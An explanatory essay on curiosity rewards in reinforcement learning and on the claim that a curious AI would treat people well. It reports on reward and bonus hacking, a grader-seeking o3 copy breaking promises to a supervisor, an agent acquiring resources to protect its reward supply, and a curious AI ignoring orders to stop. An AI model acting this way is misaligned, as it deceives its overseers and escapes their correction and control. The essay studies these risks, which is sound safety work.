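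With this bonus, a 7-billion-parameter model solved as large a share of AIME 2024 problems in 80 attempts per question as an ordinarily trained model did in 256. Its responses were also less probable according to the original model. Low probability alone could indicate gibberish, but gibberish would not have solved more problems.

A separate test comes closest to showing a noise trap. The researchers left the model unchanged, generated a large pool of responses and used the bonus to choose the most novel ones for checking. This usually found a right answer sooner than choosing at random, but it failed when they generated the pool at a high temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely. They suspect that incoherent responses looked novel without being any more likely to contain the right answer. Choosing by the bonus also failed to help some weak models and worsened the results of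 others. Because the test involved no training, it doesn't show that the bonus would teach a model to write incoherently.

### Rare final answers

Counting final answers avoids much of this problem, since many different nonsensical responses can end in the same answer. Mathematics problems also have a manageable number of possible answers. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* found that untrained models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, even over many attempts. Its bonus is the usual count-based one, 1/√N, where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question.

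A model could still game this reward by ending its response with an arbitrary number. To prevent this "bonus hacking", the researchers apply the training update only to the reasoning before the final answer. The model then can't directly learn to attach a strange answer to the same reasoning, but it could still learn reasoning that leads to strange answers.

The plain bonus helped models solve more training problems but did not reliably improve their test results. A slot machine's payout varies from one pull to the next, whereas a wrong answer to a mathematics problem stays wrong, and the researchers suspect that rewarding a model for repeating it does harm. They got better test results by subtracting a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for the first three occurrences of an answer, zero for the fourth and negative from then on.

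Penalising repetition within a batch of eight responses raised the average number of different answers on unsolved problems from 4.8 to 5.4. A model could in principle avoid the penalty by giving the same eight distinct wrong answers in every batch, so the penalty does not guarantee that the model will keep trying new answers.

### When randomness ran away

The clearest reports of models producing nonsense involve entropy bonuses, an older method that rewards a model for spreading its probabilities over many tokens. An entropy bonus ignores whether a response resembles earlier ones, so it is not a curiosity reward. But a model maximizes it the same way it maximizes the reward for improbable text, by choosing every token uniformly at random.

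Verma added such a bonus after the search model's entropy collapsed. A small bonus did not stop the collapse, and with a large one the model produced what Verma calls "incoherent noise". The right size also depends on the data. *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's reasoning models, describes two runs with the same bonus. Entropy fell in the run on mathematics alone and rose sharply in the run that added code. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that entropy spiked after 1,500 steps in a run with an entropy bonus.

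*TRE* (2026) attributes the damage to the size of the vocabulary. At most points in a calculation only a few tokens make sense, and the bonus moves probability to all the others. On a number puzzle, too large a bonus lowered performance by 30%. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) says the risk also grows with the length of the response. For example, if each token has a 0.1% chance of ruining the argument, a 100-token response avoids this about 90% of the time, but a 5,000-token response does so less than 1% of the time.

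One way to limit the randomness is to slow the loss of variety instead of rewarding variety. *Magistral* raised the limit on how much a single update can increase a token's probability, so that rare but successful tokens could gain more. Verma found that a similar change only delayed the collapse. A further change, which skips the update for the roughly one token in 5,000 where high confidence coincides most strongly with a high advantage, worked better. The swings in entropy then shrank over time, and at step 750 entropy was still drifting slowly from about 0.73 toward 0.64. Neither change rewards randomness, so the model gains nothing from them by producing gibberish.

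Curiosity rewards can instead be restricted to correct answers. *ExTra* (2026) compares each response with earlier ones and rewards novelty only in correct responses, so the model gains nothing from "diverse failures". *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) applies the same restriction and limits the bonus to 20% of the highest ordinary reward. The limit is important because the method measures novelty against a frozen copy of the model. The copy never learns, so an unusual phrase stays novel however often the model repeats it.

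A correctness condition blocks responses that are entirely nonsense, though a model might still add some nonsense to a correct solution. The condition also gives no guidance on problems that the model never solves, where exploration is most needed. Gao and colleagues made the opposite choice for this reason. *ExTra* leaves the hardest problems to a separate mechanism that generates new responses from parts of earlier ones.

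### The missing noisy-TV test

No known experiment tests a language model trained with curiosity rewards on an external source of endless noise. Such a test could give the model a tool that returns random text and measure how often the model calls it. Mathematics problems contain no such source, because the checking program always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Models that search the web or run programs encounter unpredictable results much more often. Even for mathematics, the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) calls it an open question whether counts and prediction errors capture meaningful novelty in a model's reasoning.

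Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, object to calling these bonuses curiosity in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026). In their view, a curious agent must predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions as it acts, choose actions that it expects to improve them, and retain what it learns. The reward in *CDE* fails the first condition because it measures how improbable the model's own words are. It can make the model's attempts more varied without teaching it anything about its environment.

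The same paper describes systems that come closer. WorldLLM keeps a list of hypotheses in ordinary language about how its environment works and revises them after each observation. Rewarding prediction errors worked best, while rewarding learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate. WorldLLM is therefore a natural candidate for a noisy-TV test, since the prediction-error reward trapped agents in mazes. AutoDiscovery, which analyses scientific data, instead rewards experiments that change a language model's belief in a hypothesis. This reward resembles information gain and should be less vulnerable to noise, provided the model does not change its beliefs in response to random results.

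### Asking a language model what is interesting

A language model can also judge what another agent should explore, as in OMNI, a framework from 2023. According to Herrmann and Schmidhuber, its proponents argue that language models have absorbed people's sense of what is new and worthwhile from the enormous amount of human writing they were trained on. An agent can then use the model to judge which tasks look interesting before spending any effort on them, whereas it can measure learning progress only after working on a task.

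Such a judge would probably dismiss TV static at once, because people have often described it as boring. It might also reject a device that encrypts zeros and reveals the key. A language model could also supply the importance weights that Looks proposed, so no one would have to write them down.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that the method works in practice but doubt that it will generalise. The judge in effect predicts what a person would want to learn next. A machine has a different architecture and different knowledge, so how much it can learn from something may not match how interesting people find it. For instance, a long table of measurements might bore a human reader but contain a pattern that a machine could find. A language model also has no special access to what it could still learn, so it judges a subject for itself much as it would for anyone else.

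Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider this problem most serious for systems meant to improve themselves without human help. Such a system would generate its own problems, learn from them and generate harder ones. It would eventually reach subjects that no person has explored, where human writing offers little guidance about which paths are promising. They accept that all general intelligences might one day agree about what is interesting, but see no reason to assume that today's language models are close to such agreement.

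The objection is weaker for a system that is supposed to serve people, since its designers may want it to share human interests. Such a system could still waste time on subjects it has already mastered. Combining a judge with a measure of the agent's own uncertainty could reduce that waste. SENSEI, another system that Amayuelas and colleagues discuss, keeps its notion of interestingness fixed during exploration but also seeks out places where its learned world model is uncertain.

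## The claim that a curious AI would be good for people

Jürgen Schmidhuber and Elon Musk have suggested that curiosity could make AI safer. They expect that a very powerful AI seeking knowledge for its own sake would find people interesting, and so would have a reason not to harm them.

Discussions of this idea often conflate the claim that any sufficiently intelligent mind will come to value curiosity with the claim that a mind that values curiosity will treat people well. Neither claim implies the other. Every powerful AI might turn out to be curious and still treat people terribly, or curiosity might make an AI kind but never arise unless designers build it in. Someone who expects AI to turn out well without special effort needs both claims. Musk, who wants to build curiosity in deliberately, needs only the second claim and a reliable way to do so.

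### Whether intelligence brings curiosity

More knowledge makes almost any goal easier to reach. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that very different kinds of intelligent agents will probably pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, because these help with so many final goals. He warns against picturing these intermediate goals as felt drives. For example, most adults have good reason to file a tax return, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

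In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, distinguishes three meanings of "curiosity". It can mean behaviours that help an agent understand the world, such as noticing surprises and looking into them. It can also mean the drive that evolution used to produce those behaviours in people, or the pleasure in discovery that people value for itself. A powerful AI needs the behaviours, but Soares sees no reason to conclude that it will have the drive or value the pleasure.

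An agent could get the behaviours from a calculation instead. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky discuss someone who notices an odd patch of soil, digs out of sheer curiosity and finds treasure. A mind without curiosity could do as well if it knew how often odd patches pay off. Suppose that one patch in 1,000 hides something worth 5,000 and that digging costs 2. Each dig then earns

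5,000/1,000 − 2 = 3

on average, and the agent should dig. If digging cost 6, it should walk on. This is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information. A fact that could not change any of the agent's choices has a value of zero, so an agent of this kind would study people only as far as the results were useful to it.

Some readers of Soares's essay disagreed, including one who expects powerful minds to have a curiosity drive by default because of how they become powerful. A superintelligence may be able to calculate when exploring is worthwhile, but a half-trained system cannot, and a curiosity reward gives it something to learn from in the meantime, as in the nine-room maze. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber (2024) predicts that AIs without the freedom to set their own goals will not become as smart as those that have it.

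Another reader thinks the value of curiosity depends on the circumstances. Curiosity is useful if the world is unpredictable but learnable, and if the agent remembers what it finds and lives long enough to use it. A large population of robots that share all their experience might need very little curiosity. Each robot could keep acting on one hypothesis until the robot succeeded or broke, and the rest would learn from the result.

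Soares and Yudkowsky accept that training could leave an AI with some kind of exploratory instinct, but add that the AI might later replace it with a more efficient calculation. Whether it did so would depend on why it explored. Bostrom points out that an agent has a reason to protect its final goals, because a future self without them would not pursue them. An AI that valued discovery for its own sake would therefore have a reason to keep its curiosity, while one that explored only to serve other goals would lose nothing by replacing it. The arguments make curious behaviour in a powerful AI very likely, but they don't establish whether it would value knowledge for its own sake.

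### Why a curious AI might spare people

Schmidhuber's argument is closely related to his theory of compression progress. People discover and create regularities, in music as well as in physics, so an agent that enjoys finding regularities would benefit from having people around. Soares and Yudkowsky reject this argument, which they summarise in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* as the claim that an AI with a taste for simplicity would love humans because they are such good simplifiers.

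In interviews, Schmidhuber has put more weight on AIs' interest in their origins. He told The Hindu, in *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), that AIs would be fascinated by people as long as the AIs did not understand life and civilisation. According to the summary of a 2025 interview, *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs*, he expects this fascination to motivate them to protect life.

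Schmidhuber says in *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, that AIs will lose interest in life once they understand it, as anyone does with things they understand. This fits his theory, in which a fully understood subject earns no more reward. People's safety would then depend on the AIs being elsewhere. Schmidhuber told The Hindu that AIs will emigrate to space, where there is a billion times more sunlight than on Earth, and have little to do with humans. He also argued that people are much smarter than frogs but have no desire to exterminate them.

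Schmidhuber also admitted that people have wiped out many species by accident. That is a serious concession, because people often destroy a species they have no interest in by taking the land it lives on. An AI that is indifferent to people would be safe for them only while it did not need the same things. The most dangerous period would be before the AIs leave, since they would have to build their first factories and rockets from the Earth's resources. Schmidhuber could reply that this is also when they would find people most interesting. But they might finish learning about people before they leave.

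Musk expects an AI's interest in people to protect them for much longer. At the public launch of his company xAI in July 2023, he said the safest AI would be as curious and truth-seeking as possible. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, quotes his reason, which is that to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity." He added that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined are probably less interesting than humanity.

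He gave a fuller version in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and that an AI can do that only if it is curious and continues to exist. It would therefore want intelligence to survive, spread and take many different forms. It would also want to understand where humanity is heading. Killing everyone would free enough resources for very few extra robots, all much alike, and the AI would never find out how humanity might have developed.

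As Musk argues, an AI would give up little by sparing people. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that left the Earth alone and used all the rest would lose less than a billionth of the available solar energy. In return it would keep the only civilisation anyone has found, which it could not bring back later. An AI that does not yet know what it will want to ask about people has a good reason to wait before destroying the evidence. Musk told Patel that he was talking only about probabilities, and that trying to give an AI such a mission is better than not trying.

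### A value that belongs to no one culture

Curiosity also appeals to people who worry about moral disagreement, because a love of knowledge seems to leave moral questions open. Musk said in 2023 that anyone who tries to program morality into an AI has to ask whose morality it should be. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes this remark in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He rejects the plan but sympathises with the worry. An AI trained on the values of one professional class in San Francisco in 2023 could end moral progress, even if those values were fairly good. Most people once accepted slavery, and an AI that had fixed the values of that time in place would have been a disaster.

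Musk also worried that training an AI to follow a moral code makes it easy to produce an AI that does the exact opposite. He called this the Waluigi problem, after Luigi's evil counterpart in the video games. Alexander doubts that this happens often. Even if it did, training an AI to be curious would be no safer, since the opposite of a curious AI would prefer dull moon dust to interesting cities and act on that preference.

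The word "curious" poses a problem for the appeal to neutrality. The essay *maximal curiousity is not useful*, which discusses the same proposal, points out that nobody is equally curious about all truths. A child may love dinosaurs and hate history homework, and most people would rather hear gossip about a friend than learn how many electrons a carbon atom has. To build an AI with human curiosity, designers would have to reconcile the tastes of billions of people, turn the result into a training goal and make sure the AI adopted it. They would face the same three tasks to give it human morality.

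A mathematical measure such as information gain is easier to specify than human curiosity, and it avoids imposing one culture's taste, such as a preference for dinosaurs over history. But it gives no reason to expect a special interest in people, because it counts a bit of information about a person the same as a bit about a pebble. Human curiosity does favour people, but it is as hard to specify as human values. Musk's argument needs a kind of curiosity that is neutral and still reliably prefers humanity, and he has not described one.

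### What happens to the things scientists study

Alexander's best-known objection is that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely benefit. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. *maximal curiousity is not useful* adds that the AI could leave poverty and disease in place to see how people cope, or stop ageing for only a few people to observe a society with an immortal elite.

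A curious observer sometimes has a reason to leave its subject alone. A biologist who wants to know how wolves behave in the wild has to leave them there, because a wolf in a laboratory behaves differently. When Patel observed that humans try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to expand, Musk replied that humans could have exterminated chimpanzees but have created protected zones for them. By analogy, an AI that wanted to see what free people do would have to leave them free.

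Some questions, however, require an experiment. Suppose the AI wants to know whether loneliness shortens lives. Observation could show that lonely people die younger, but illness might have made them lonely. Isolating a randomly chosen half of a large group for thirty years would give a much clearer answer. Human researchers do not run that experiment because they, or the committees that supervise them, care about the participants. An AI that valued only knowledge would not have that reason to refuse.

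The reserves are also weak evidence that curiosity leads to protection, because many people support them out of care for chimpanzees and not only to learn from them. Soares and Yudkowsky make a similar point about hens. Farm managers who wanted as many eggs as possible put hens in terrible conditions, and the pressure to treat the birds better comes from people who care about their welfare. Patel asked whether a reserve was the best that humans could hope for. Musk answered that an AI with the right values would want to expand human civilisation, but that answer relies on values other than curiosity.

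The AI could also stop treating people well once it had learned enough, if the good treatment was only an experiment. Alexander recalls that scientists have built colonies for extremely contented rats to see what would happen. Once they knew the result, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long a rat struggles before it drowns.

### Whether something else would be more interesting

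Musk compares humanity with rocks or identical robots, but a powerful AI would have many other options. In the interview, Patel suggested that the AI could turn people into something more interesting, or build a million different kinds of robots. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that leaving people alone would hardly be the best way for an AI to get as much interest as possible out of the universe.

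Soares and Yudkowsky illustrate the general argument with a neutral example, an AI that loves symmetry. It would have little reason to protect people for their symmetrical bodies or for the symmetrical things they make, such as car wheels, because it could arrange the same atoms more symmetrically or build better wheel factories. Even if it had an odd taste that only human bodies could satisfy, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies using few resources. Farmers have similarly bred some chickens with such large breasts that they cannot walk. Soares and Yudkowsky conclude that free, healthy and happy people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, including the problem of producing truths or puzzles.

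A defender of Musk could reply that curiosity differs from a love of symmetry because it runs out. A second identical wheel is as symmetrical as the first, but a second identical puzzle teaches nothing. Suppose that humanity offers an AI 100 units of interest and that a specially designed society offers 1,000. If the AI had to choose one, it would choose the designed society. But suppose that each further society of this design teaches it 10% less than the one before. The twenty-third then offers only

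1,000 × 0.9²² ≈ 98

and the AI would rather study humanity. This is perhaps the best way to understand Musk's remark to Patel that variety matters as well as quantity. With nearly all of the Sun's energy available elsewhere, the AI could build its twenty-two societies and still have no need of the Earth.

The same decline applies to humanity, though. If each period of study also makes people 10% less interesting, their 100 units fall below 10 after twenty-two periods, while the AI can invent new designs. Needing few resources would not protect people if the AI expected even less benefit from keeping them. They would remain worth keeping only if they kept offering something that no design could match, or if the AI had more resources than it could use.

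Unlike a designed society, humanity is the civilisation that built the AI. If the AI wants to know about its own origins, as Schmidhuber expects, a designed society could not replace humanity as a subject of study. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Soares and Yudkowsky reply that an AI interested in history could keep records instead of living people, perhaps by preserving their brains or storing the arrangement of their atoms in a file. Musk's emphasis on humanity's future partly answers this objection, since a record of people in 2026 would not show what their descendants did in 3026. It is a complete answer only if the AI could not predict or simulate that future.

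### Billions of people or a sample

Alexander suspects that the AI would dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then study simulations. For many questions, a few thousand would be plenty. With 10,000 randomly chosen people, the uncertainty in an average is 1% of the typical difference between individuals. Keeping all 8 billion would reduce that to about 0.001%, so the AI would need 800,000 times as many people for an estimate about 900 times as precise.

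A curious AI would want to know about more than averages. If one person in a million has some remarkable ability, a random sample of 10,000 people has only a 1% chance of including one, while the whole population has about 8,000. A group of 10,000 would also have no world economy or great cities to study. These are good reasons for the AI to keep a large population, or at least to look carefully before reducing it. But the people it kept would not necessarily be free, and an AI studying whole societies might want to see how some of them collapse.

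An AI that simulated people would still need real ones to check whether the simulated ones behave correctly, especially in new situations, but it could do that with a small group. Alexander adds that if cruder simulations were good enough for its questions, the AI might settle for something like the inhabitants of the game *SimCity*, who have little more than preferences about traffic.

### Knowing everything or finding things out

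"Understanding the universe" can mean having no questions left or the activity of answering them, and which one an AI pursues could decide whether people survive. Musk expects the AI to be curious about where humanity will go, and Mowshowitz remarks that the easiest answer is "nowhere". Alexander imagines an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. During training, it might explore lost cities and distant moons. Later, when it had the power, it might destroy the solar system, because an empty one holds no unknown facts.

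Suppose an AI has 1,000 unanswered yes-or-no questions about people, with yes and no equally likely for each. An AI that wants to have no open questions about the world as it is can achieve this by investigating them all or by removing the people they concern. An AI that values gaining information gains up to 1,000 bits by investigating and almost nothing by removing the people. Musk's defenders can therefore avoid this objection by asking for an AI that values learning. Such an AI would still have less and less reason to keep people as it answered its questions, and it might make discoveries more easily by creating its own puzzles, as in Yudkowsky's encryption argument.

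Alexander thinks that most formal definitions of curiosity have a weakness of this kind, where something people would find very boring satisfies the definition better than anything they care about. He also doubts that designers could install the definition they wanted. Training rewards an AI for behaviour that looks curious, and many different goals produce the same behaviour until the AI is powerful enough to act on the differences. He acknowledges that this problem affects every proposed goal, but he believes that narrowly missing the intended goal is unusually bad in the case of curiosity, since some of the similar goals involve vivisection.

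### Curiosity alongside other values

Alexander calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it is not the whole plan for keeping people safe. This weaker proposal avoids most of the objections, since an AI that also cared about people would refuse to experiment on them or store them in a file. But then the AI's care for people, rather than its curiosity, is what protects them. Musk seems to want some of that care too. He told Patel that he would remind Grok, xAI's AI model, to "expand human consciousness", an instruction that would be unnecessary if curiosity were enough.

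Patel also pressed Musk on whether truth-seeking makes anyone good, pointing out that scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries. Musk replied that people trapped in a system do not necessarily believe in it. That may excuse some of the scientists, but it does not answer the question. Their respect for the truth about physics did not keep their work from serving those governments, and an AI could be just as rigorous about physics without caring what happened to anyone.

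The remaining disagreement is about control. Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders, because its owner could order it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it began to cut people open. An AI that was curious from the start might ignore an order to stop. He recognises that Musk does not want to be a dictator, but argues that choosing the AI's final value also decides everyone's future, and that Musk could not reverse the choice. Musk answered in 2026 that nobody will be able to control machines with a million times the intelligence of all living people, so their values are what matters. If he is right, nobody will be able to correct mistakes in those values later, and designers would need much stronger evidence that curiosity is safe before relying on it.

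## What the failures of small agents say about a powerful curious AI

Most of the experimental evidence about curious machines comes from agents in mazes and video games. Those agents could not build anything, plan far ahead or find out how their reward worked. Some of their failures follow from how the curiosity reward is defined and would affect any agent that pursued that reward. Others came from weaknesses that a powerful AI would not share.

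### Whether a better learner escapes the noise

When the reward is prediction error, a better learner gets stuck sooner. In the earlier example, the reward for visiting a corridor fell by a tenth each time, and the agent went there fourteen times before settling at the coin-flip screen, which earned 0.25 per step. Suppose a more capable agent halves its error with every visit. Its visits earn 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so it should leave for the screen after the third. It also has less reason to look for new corridors. Three visits to a new one earn 1.75, which is only 1 more than three steps at the screen, so a four-step walk through familiar places to get there would cancel the gain. For the slower learner, a walk of up to sixteen steps would still have been worthwhile.

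Greater capability would remove some other traps. The agent that kept firing at walls was probably too weak a learner to predict the effect of its shots, and a lamp on a ten-step timer would not trap an agent that remembered more than four frames. A powerful AI could also predict much that looks random to us, such as the output of a badly designed random-number generator. Burda and colleagues expected purely curious agents to improve along with their learning algorithms, because their agent got much further through *Super Mario Bros.* when they ran more copies of the game in parallel. But that game had no noisy TV, and outside games every camera sensor produces noise.

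Capability helps when the reward is information gain. Suppose an agent is learning how often a coin lands heads. After many flips, it gains only about 0.72/n bits from the nth flip, so going from a thousand flips to a million adds about 5 bits. If the coin is fair, an agent rewarded for surprise earns 999,000 bits from the same flips. Plain noise therefore won't trap a capable agent for long if it really pursues information gain, but an agent trained on a rough estimate of information gain might still pursue the errors in the estimate. When the reward is compression progress, capability adds a new danger, because only a capable agent could build the device that encrypts zeros and then reveals the key.

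### Four formulas and a human city

The table ranks four things an agent could spend its time on, from most rewarding (1) to least (4). They are a screen that shows new random pixels at every step; an ordinary room in which nothing moves; a device that repeatedly encrypts a long run of zeros and then reveals the key, using a new key each time; and a city of millions of people. The ranking assumes that all four supply data at the same rate and that the agent stays with each for a long time. It also assumes that the agent cannot break the cipher and that its compressor saves nothing on an encrypted stream until the key arrives.

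| Reward | Static | Unexplored room | Encrypted stream with key | Human city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 1 (tie) | 4 | 1 (tie) | 3 |
| Visit counts, by picture | 1 (tie) | 4 | 1 (tie) | 1 (tie) |
| Visit counts, by place | 3 (tie) | 2 | 3 (tie) | 1 |
| Information gain | 3 (tie) | 2 | 3 (tie) | 1 |
| Compression progress | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Prediction error ranks the static and the encrypted stream equally, above the city, because the agent can predict neither, while much of what happens in a city is routine. Information gain favors the city because the agent can learn the most from it. Compression progress ranks the encrypted stream first because the key lets the agent shrink the data to almost nothing, whereas even a well-understood crowd contains plenty of detail that no theory can compress.

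Visit counts produce two rankings because someone has to decide which observations count as the same. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that when there are more possible objects than an agent can ever meet, a count depends entirely on how the agent groups similar ones. If every picture counts separately, the agent never sees a repeat at the screen, the device or the city. If the agent counts places, it earns a total reward of about 2,000 for a million steps at one screen and about 186,000 for a million steps spread evenly over a city with 10,000 places.

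These disagreements are a problem for the claim that intelligent minds will converge on curiosity, since it is unclear which form of curiosity they would converge on. A defender of the claim could reply that the formulas are rough attempts at the same thing. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect their results on compression progress to largely carry over to the other measures of learning, and information gain and compression progress both rank the city above the room and the room above static. Researchers also moved away from plain prediction error once they saw its failures, and a wiser mind might do the same.

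The researchers considered watching static a failure because they judged success by whether an agent explored mazes, rather than by the reward formula. An agent that valued prediction error for its own sake would consider watching static a success. An agent that explored only to serve other goals would use none of these formulas. It would calculate the value of information, which depends on those goals.

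Herrmann and Schmidhuber also describe a kind of interest that seems closer to what people mean by the word. A new object can reveal structure in what the agent already knows, as learning a language makes sense of a whole library. A reward for such connections might favor a city, but it would not exclude the device, because the key also reveals structure in a stream already in the agent's memory. Excluding the device would require a judgement about which connections matter, based on something other than the number of bits saved.

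### An agent that wants its screen left on

An AI absorbed in watching static may seem like the safest kind, because it needs only a screen and some electricity. If the screen fills its whole view, it gains nothing from a second one. The agents in the mazes did no harm beyond wasting their training time.

They also had nothing to protect. Nobody threatened to switch off the TV, and the agents had no action that could have prevented it. Suppose that in each step there is a 1% chance that someone removes the screen for good. An agent that discounts future rewards by 1% per step values an uninterrupted supply at 25, but with this risk the screen is worth only

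0.25 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 12.6

Suppose it could remove the risk by spending k steps away from the screen, earning nothing and still facing the risk during that time. This is worthwhile if

25 × (0.99 × 0.99)ᵏ > 12.6

which holds for up to 34 steps. An agent that discounts by only 0.01% per step would give up more than 450 steps. One that discounts by 10% would not give up a single one.

The danger depends on how far ahead the agent looks and what it can do. A patient and capable agent might also want spare screens and power supplies. If each supply has an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, two will both fail in the same year about once in 10,000 years, and three about once in a million. Each added supply reduces the risk by less than the last, but an agent with no other use for its resources has no reason to stop adding them.

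An agent can protect its reward only if it can plan for it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking, where a model earns high reward in ways its designers did not intend, from reward-seeking, where it reasons about what will earn reward and acts on that reasoning. His example of hacking without seeking is a well-known agent that drove a boat in circles in a racing game. That agent had no concept of what was scoring it, and the same is almost certainly true of the agents in front of the TV, so we can infer little from their passivity about an agent that understands where its reward comes from. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, warn that a reward-seeker might, in the limit, try to seize the process that produces its reward.

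### A world without level designers

Curious agents often scored well in games, probably because designers put new things along the path to success. Burda and colleagues compare these designers to architects, urban planners and gardeners. The comparison suggests a reason for optimism, since an AI would also spend much of its time in surroundings that people have arranged for other people. For example, textbooks put easy material first, and streets lead to places worth visiting.

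There is also some evidence from less guided settings. Curious agents controlling simulated robots learned to strike balls and to walk, although nobody designed the robots to lead a player through a story. Burda and colleagues also mention babies, who seem to explore without a goal and learn skills they need later. They mention earlier experiments too, in which agents that first trained on curiosity alone learned a new task faster.

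These examples support the idea that curiosity builds useful skills, but they don't show whether the agent will use those skills well. Babies are a poor guide to that, because they are too weak to do much damage and adults watch them and move knives out of reach.

Failure is also boring in games in a way that it isn't in the world. When the player in *Breakout* loses the last life, the same wall of bricks returns. After a flood or a war, nothing resets, and almost everyone faces a new situation. Suppose that a power station breaks down on one day in 100 and the agent cannot predict which. A normal day earns the agent 0.01 bits of surprisal and a breakdown earns 6.6. If the agent caused the breakdown, it would expect it and be less surprised, but it might still be unable to predict which parts would fail and what people would do.

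An agent that could be destroyed in the accident would have a reason to protect itself, since it would miss everything it might have seen later, but this gives it no reason to protect anyone else. In *Breakout*, the curious agent protected its lives because losing one interrupted its exploration. The deaths of people in a distant town would not interrupt an AI's exploration in this way.

### What a trained model comes to want

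Training does not guarantee that an AI will pursue the formula its designers wrote, although the argument so far has assumed that it will. The formula determines which behaviour the training algorithm makes more likely, and a model might end up with exploratory habits but no particular attachment to knowledge. It might instead come to value discovery, or to want a high score from the grader, meaning whatever program does the scoring.

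Højmark and colleagues tested for this last motive in OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason. They used copies saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. A model that wants to please the grader usually behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, so the researchers had to set the two in conflict. They generated thousands of fictitious documents, including news articles and internal memos, and trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader preferred something and the developers preferred the opposite. Another copy read documents with the preferences exchanged. Write R₁ for how often the model does the thing after learning that the grader wants it, and R₂ for how often it does so after learning that the developers want it and the grader does not. The measure is

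Δ = log[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − log[R₂ / (1 − R₂)]

and a positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers checked the method on models that they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time.

In one test, o3 had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. The copy from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the copy from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. Learning that the grader rewarded completion rather than honesty therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early copy and by nearly 70 in the late one. In 14 coding tests on pure style, such as single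 or double quotation marks, the model also tended to side more with the grader as training continued. Its choices between users and developers changed comparatively little.

The researchers limit their claims to the settings they tested, which mostly involved code, and say that a model may seek reward in one context and not in another. The method also cannot show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as protection against being modified. The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect.

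None of these models had a curiosity reward. If the result for o3 carried over to a model that did, that model would explore because it believed the grader wanted exploration. The same method could test this, using documents in which the grader prefers repetition and the developers prefer discovery. A model that valued knowledge should keep exploring. If it stopped, the training would not have given it the value Musk wants, even though its behaviour had looked curious until then.

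Curiosity rewards might even make reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to support the hypothesis that more diverse training favors reward-seeking, because reasoning about the reward works in more environments than any particular habit does. Under a curiosity reward, the behavior that earns reward also keeps changing. Opening doors earns less once the rooms behind them are familiar, but a model that works out what currently scores well can keep earning reward. The comparison with diverse training is only an analogy, and a model that valued novelty for its own sake would earn about as much reward.

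In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and six colleagues proposed a way to quantify such arguments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers want to help developers identify and address the pressures that make misaligned traits more common. They tested the framework on several training methods and models.

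A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

change in average trait = covariance of trait and growth factor / average growth factor

Suppose half of a model's responses express fascination with their subject, and an update multiplies the probability of successful responses by 1.1 and that of failed ones by 0.9. If 60% of the fascinated responses succeed and 40% of the others do, the average factor is 1.02 for fascinated responses and 0.98 for the rest. The share of fascinated responses then rises from 50% to 51%, although the reward does not depend on fascination. In a small simulated policy trained with GRPO, traits linked to success likewise became more common, traits linked to failure became less common, and traits that no response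 displayed could not spread.

If treating people well helped a model learn during training, good treatment could become more common along with curiosity. Recklessness could too, if reckless responses found more that was new. The equation describes how often a trait appears, but not whether the model values it or how the model will behave outside its training environments. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that such agents often pursue unintended goals in unfamiliar environments, and that salient features are an important influence.

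Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favor, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers can make good motives more competitive by reducing the conflict between what they want and what they reward. This is hard with curiosity, because developers usually add a curiosity reward to get the agent to do something else, such as reach a goal in a maze.

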